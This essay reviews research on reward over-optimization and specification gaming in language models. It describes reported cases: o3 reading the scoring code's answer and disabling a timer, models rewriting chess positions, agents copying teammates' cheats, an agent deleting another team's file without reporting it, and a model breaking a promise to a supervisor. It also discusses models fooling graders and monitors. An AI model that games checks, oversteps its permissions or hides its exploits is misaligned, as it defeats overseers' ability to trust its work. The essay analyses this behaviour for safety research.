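Over-optimization happens when an optimizer is too strong for its reward and begins to exploit flaws in that reward. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* describes it as a classic reinforcement learning problem that has returned in a new form with reasoning models.

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained other reward models, the proxies, to imitate it. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and recorded what the large model thought of the results. Its score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

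Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in the true score and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized model has moved from the original. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Larger proxies did better and allowed more optimization before the true score fell.

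For best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 (invented values), and the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, as in the earlier formula for a single selection.

| Answers sampled | Distance d | Gain in true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

In best-of-n sampling, the first ten samples bring most of the benefit, and it takes about a million to lose more than half of it. Over-optimization is slow because the distance d grows slowly with n. Reaching a KL divergence of 100 would take about 10⁴⁴ samples. Reinforcement learning can go much further, since each update moves the model a little more. Its peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the decline after that is more gradual than for best-of-n.

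These curves give some support to the idea that harder optimization against a flawed score eventually does harm. But they show a falling average, which could come from many slightly worse answers as easily as from a few extreme ones. They also don't cover a model that reasons to a single answer without a reward model choosing among candidates.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested that case more directly. Specification gaming means taking an action that scores well but that the developers or users did not intend. People also call it reward hacking, although some reserve that term for exploits during training. Specification gaming overlaps with edge instantiation but is not the same, because an exploit need not be extreme.

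The researchers built eight settings in which a model could game its task. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, a customer service agent could hide the link to its feedback form from angry customers. They varied how much the models reasoned, giving some a budget of 2,480 or 16,000 tokens.

All six models gamed their tasks more often at the higher setting, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced the rate. The two Claude models gamed their tasks at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had considered reasons why more reasoning might raise or lower the rate. More reasoning gives a model more chances to find an exploit, and also more chances to decide against using it. The experiment suggests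 that both happen, so the amount of search is a poor guide to how extreme the outcome will be.

### Exploits in chess, programming and teams of agents

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told language models to win against a strong chess engine and let them type commands on the computer that ran the game. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview often tampered with the game, for example by rewriting the file that stored the position. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lacked the same training in reasoning, did this only after the researchers told them normal play would not work.

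Rewriting the position is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind, since it makes a win almost certain in a way the instruction didn't rule out. The models probably worked out the details during the task, because those details depended on how the researchers had set up the files. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also cheat once they had a hint. They differed from the reasoning models mostly in whether the idea came up or seemed acceptable, and training could have affected either. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also point out that this was a single toy setting.

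METR, an organization that tests AI models, found exploits in more realistic work. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer. o3's program searched the running scoring code for that answer, returned it, and disabled a step that the timer needed, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. A program that does no work is an extreme solution when the score rewards speed. In another task, o3 redefined "equal" so that any output would match the correct one.

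In METR's tests, an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large collection of mostly software tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench problem, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the full scoring code, which made the code easier to bypass and may also have prompted o3 to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

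Few of these cases happened because the model misunderstood what the user wanted. After o3 produced the plan for the graphics chip, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference in one task METR tested. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts, though the story was somewhat contrived and o3 may not have believed it.

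METR's examples suggest that o3 discovered some exploits during the task and tried others out of habit. The program for the graphics chip relied on details of that particular scorer, so o3 must have worked out at least part of the exploit during the task. In a set of programming contest problems, the model often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them, although no answers were stored. A careful search of the environment would not have led to that plan. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking because the behaviour looked like a product of training. It interprets the rest of the cheating similarly, pointing out that o3 receives no reward during a test and so must have learned in training that cheating is rewarded.

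*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that changed what models were likely to think of without changing their weights. The 20,111 agents, based on six frontier models, worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before anyone had submitted anything. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

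Vaid's results raise a practical problem for the proposal bound from the earlier section. The bound is useful only if agents rarely think of extreme plans, and a single visible example can make every agent think of one. Suppose 256 agents each have an independent 1% chance of finding an exploit. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 92%, and the others can then copy it. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

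Seeing a cheat may also change whether an agent thinks it is allowed. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most copied one labelled as rejected, but only 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier, compared with 32% if their earlier record had also been empty. All the groups had the same weights, so training cannot explain the differences between them, though it may explain why the agents were so ready to copy.

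In 2026, agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models also left their test environments and took unauthorized actions online. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British safety evaluation in which this happened.

### Telling discovery from habit

A model's written reasoning can help show where an exploit came from. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which models received clues to the answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from the reasoning. If the same holds for exploits, a complicated exploit that the model works out during a task should be visible in its written reasoning, but a habitual or very easy one need not be.

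By this standard, some cheating looks more like habit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cybersecurity tasks where they have to break into a simulated system to find a hidden code. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes broke the rules, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system outside the task. The models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their reasoning. However, one model, Opus 4.7, decides when to write out its reasoning and rarely did so for those actions. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and went ahead anyway.

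Researchers can also plant an exploit that the model can't have seen before. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts a set of command-line tasks for agents by adding a hidden shortcut to each. A program can detect when an agent takes the shortcut, so nobody has to judge whether the agent cheated. Efroni also varies how much the instructions reveal about the shortcut, to test whether a warning works against exploits that its writer did not foresee. If an agent uses a new shortcut without a hint, it found that shortcut during the task, though it may have learned in training to look for shortcuts.

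Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues provide evidence on that last point by comparing four pairs of openly available models, each before and after reinforcement learning. Training in reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, although one coding setting covered only three of the pairs. Much of the training had used mathematics and coding problems, so we would expect a larger increase in coding if the models had learned particular tricks. The increase in the other settings, though smaller, suggests that something more general changed too.

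Part of the increase is due to ability, since some of the untrained models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them. In one setting, models had to summarize several articles, but the file for one was empty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. To do this, a model must be able to find and understand the scoring code. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how much of the gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much came from the general style of reasoning that such training teaches.

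The most informative test so far changes what a model believes about its grader, the person or program that scores its work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain way of writing code while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

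grader gap = rate(grader wants f, leadership opposes it) − rate(grader opposes f, leadership wants it)

where each rate measures how often the copy's code contains the feature f instead of its opposite. For example, if the first copy uses f in 80% of cases and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that simply had a habit of using f would do so equally often in both cases, giving a gap of zero. A large positive gap means that the model adjusts its behaviour to whatever it thinks the grader rewards.

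They applied the test to versions of o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training continued. When they instead put two other authorities in conflict, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed close to zero. As a check, they tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat. Its gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

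*Measuring Reward-Seeking* also reports a test of honesty in which the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. What the model thought the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version of o3 than in the early version. In a simpler case from the same paper, a model answered 4 when a request for a random odd number came with a stray note describing a grader that rewarded even ones.

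These results suggest a third explanation for an exploit, besides discovery and habit. Training may teach a model to pursue a high score without teaching it any particular exploit, and the model may then work out at runtime how to raise the score in a situation it has never seen. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this from a narrow trick, such as marking every difficult test as one to skip, which a model could repeat without reasoning about reward. Developers can remove a known trick by penalizing it, but a model that pursues the score can look for another.

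The o3 versions came from one training run and had not yet had safety training, so they may differ from the models people use. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that models that had already had safety training also began to reason more about reward when given further capabilities training. The author had not studied this in depth. One reader tentatively concluded that safety training undoes the drive toward reward, or at least hides it, and that more reinforcement learning then brings it back.

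### Similar abilities and different rates of cheating

Recent comparisons don't show that the most capable models cheat most, as we would expect if capable search led inevitably to exploits. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using and doesn't report it.

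| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, and that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5.

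AISI likewise found no clear trend between capability and attempted cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and concluded that training details have a large influence. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models, across settings largely unrelated to Gray Swan's.

This evidence can be read as supporting the worry about learned search. Models with ordinary, fixed weights find solutions that nobody intended, and some of these are extreme, like the program that did no work. Models can do this in environments that are new to them, by reading the scoring code and reasoning about it. A low rate of cheating does not remove the danger if an organization runs a model many times. At 0.8%, a million tasks like Gray Swan's would involve about 8,000 cases of cheating.

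On the other reading, search has no fixed tendency towards exploits, and training largely determines what a model looks for and which of its ideas it acts on. We can write the chance of an exploit as

P(exploit) = P(model thinks of it) × P(model uses it, given that it has thought of it)

Greater capability should usually raise the first factor. If GPT-6.2 Astra can think of at least as many exploits as Gemini 3.8 Flash, its low rate must come from the second factor. This fits Turner's view that an agent can plan well without searching for whatever its evaluator would rate highest. But Gray Swan measures only the product of the two factors. A model might also score well because training has stopped it from considering exploits. It might then behave differently after seeing a teammate use one, as Vaid's agents did.

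Low rates of cheating could also come from a model that pursues reward, since it will not cheat if it predicts that the grader punishes cheating. In a test, it may look the same as a model whose goal is to do the task properly. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-pursuing model could do well on safety evaluations and then behave differently where nobody is grading it. METR warned in 2025 that penalizing the exploits a monitor catches may teach models to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and thought it might be better to fix the flaw in the scoring code each time.

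Applying Højmark and colleagues' method to the models at both ends of Gray Swan's table would help decide between these explanations. If GPT-6.2 Astra behaved the same after coming to believe that graders reward cheating, its low rate would reflect something more stable than a belief about the test. If its rate rose sharply, the model would still be searching for whatever scores highest, and its good behaviour would depend on how well people had designed the score.
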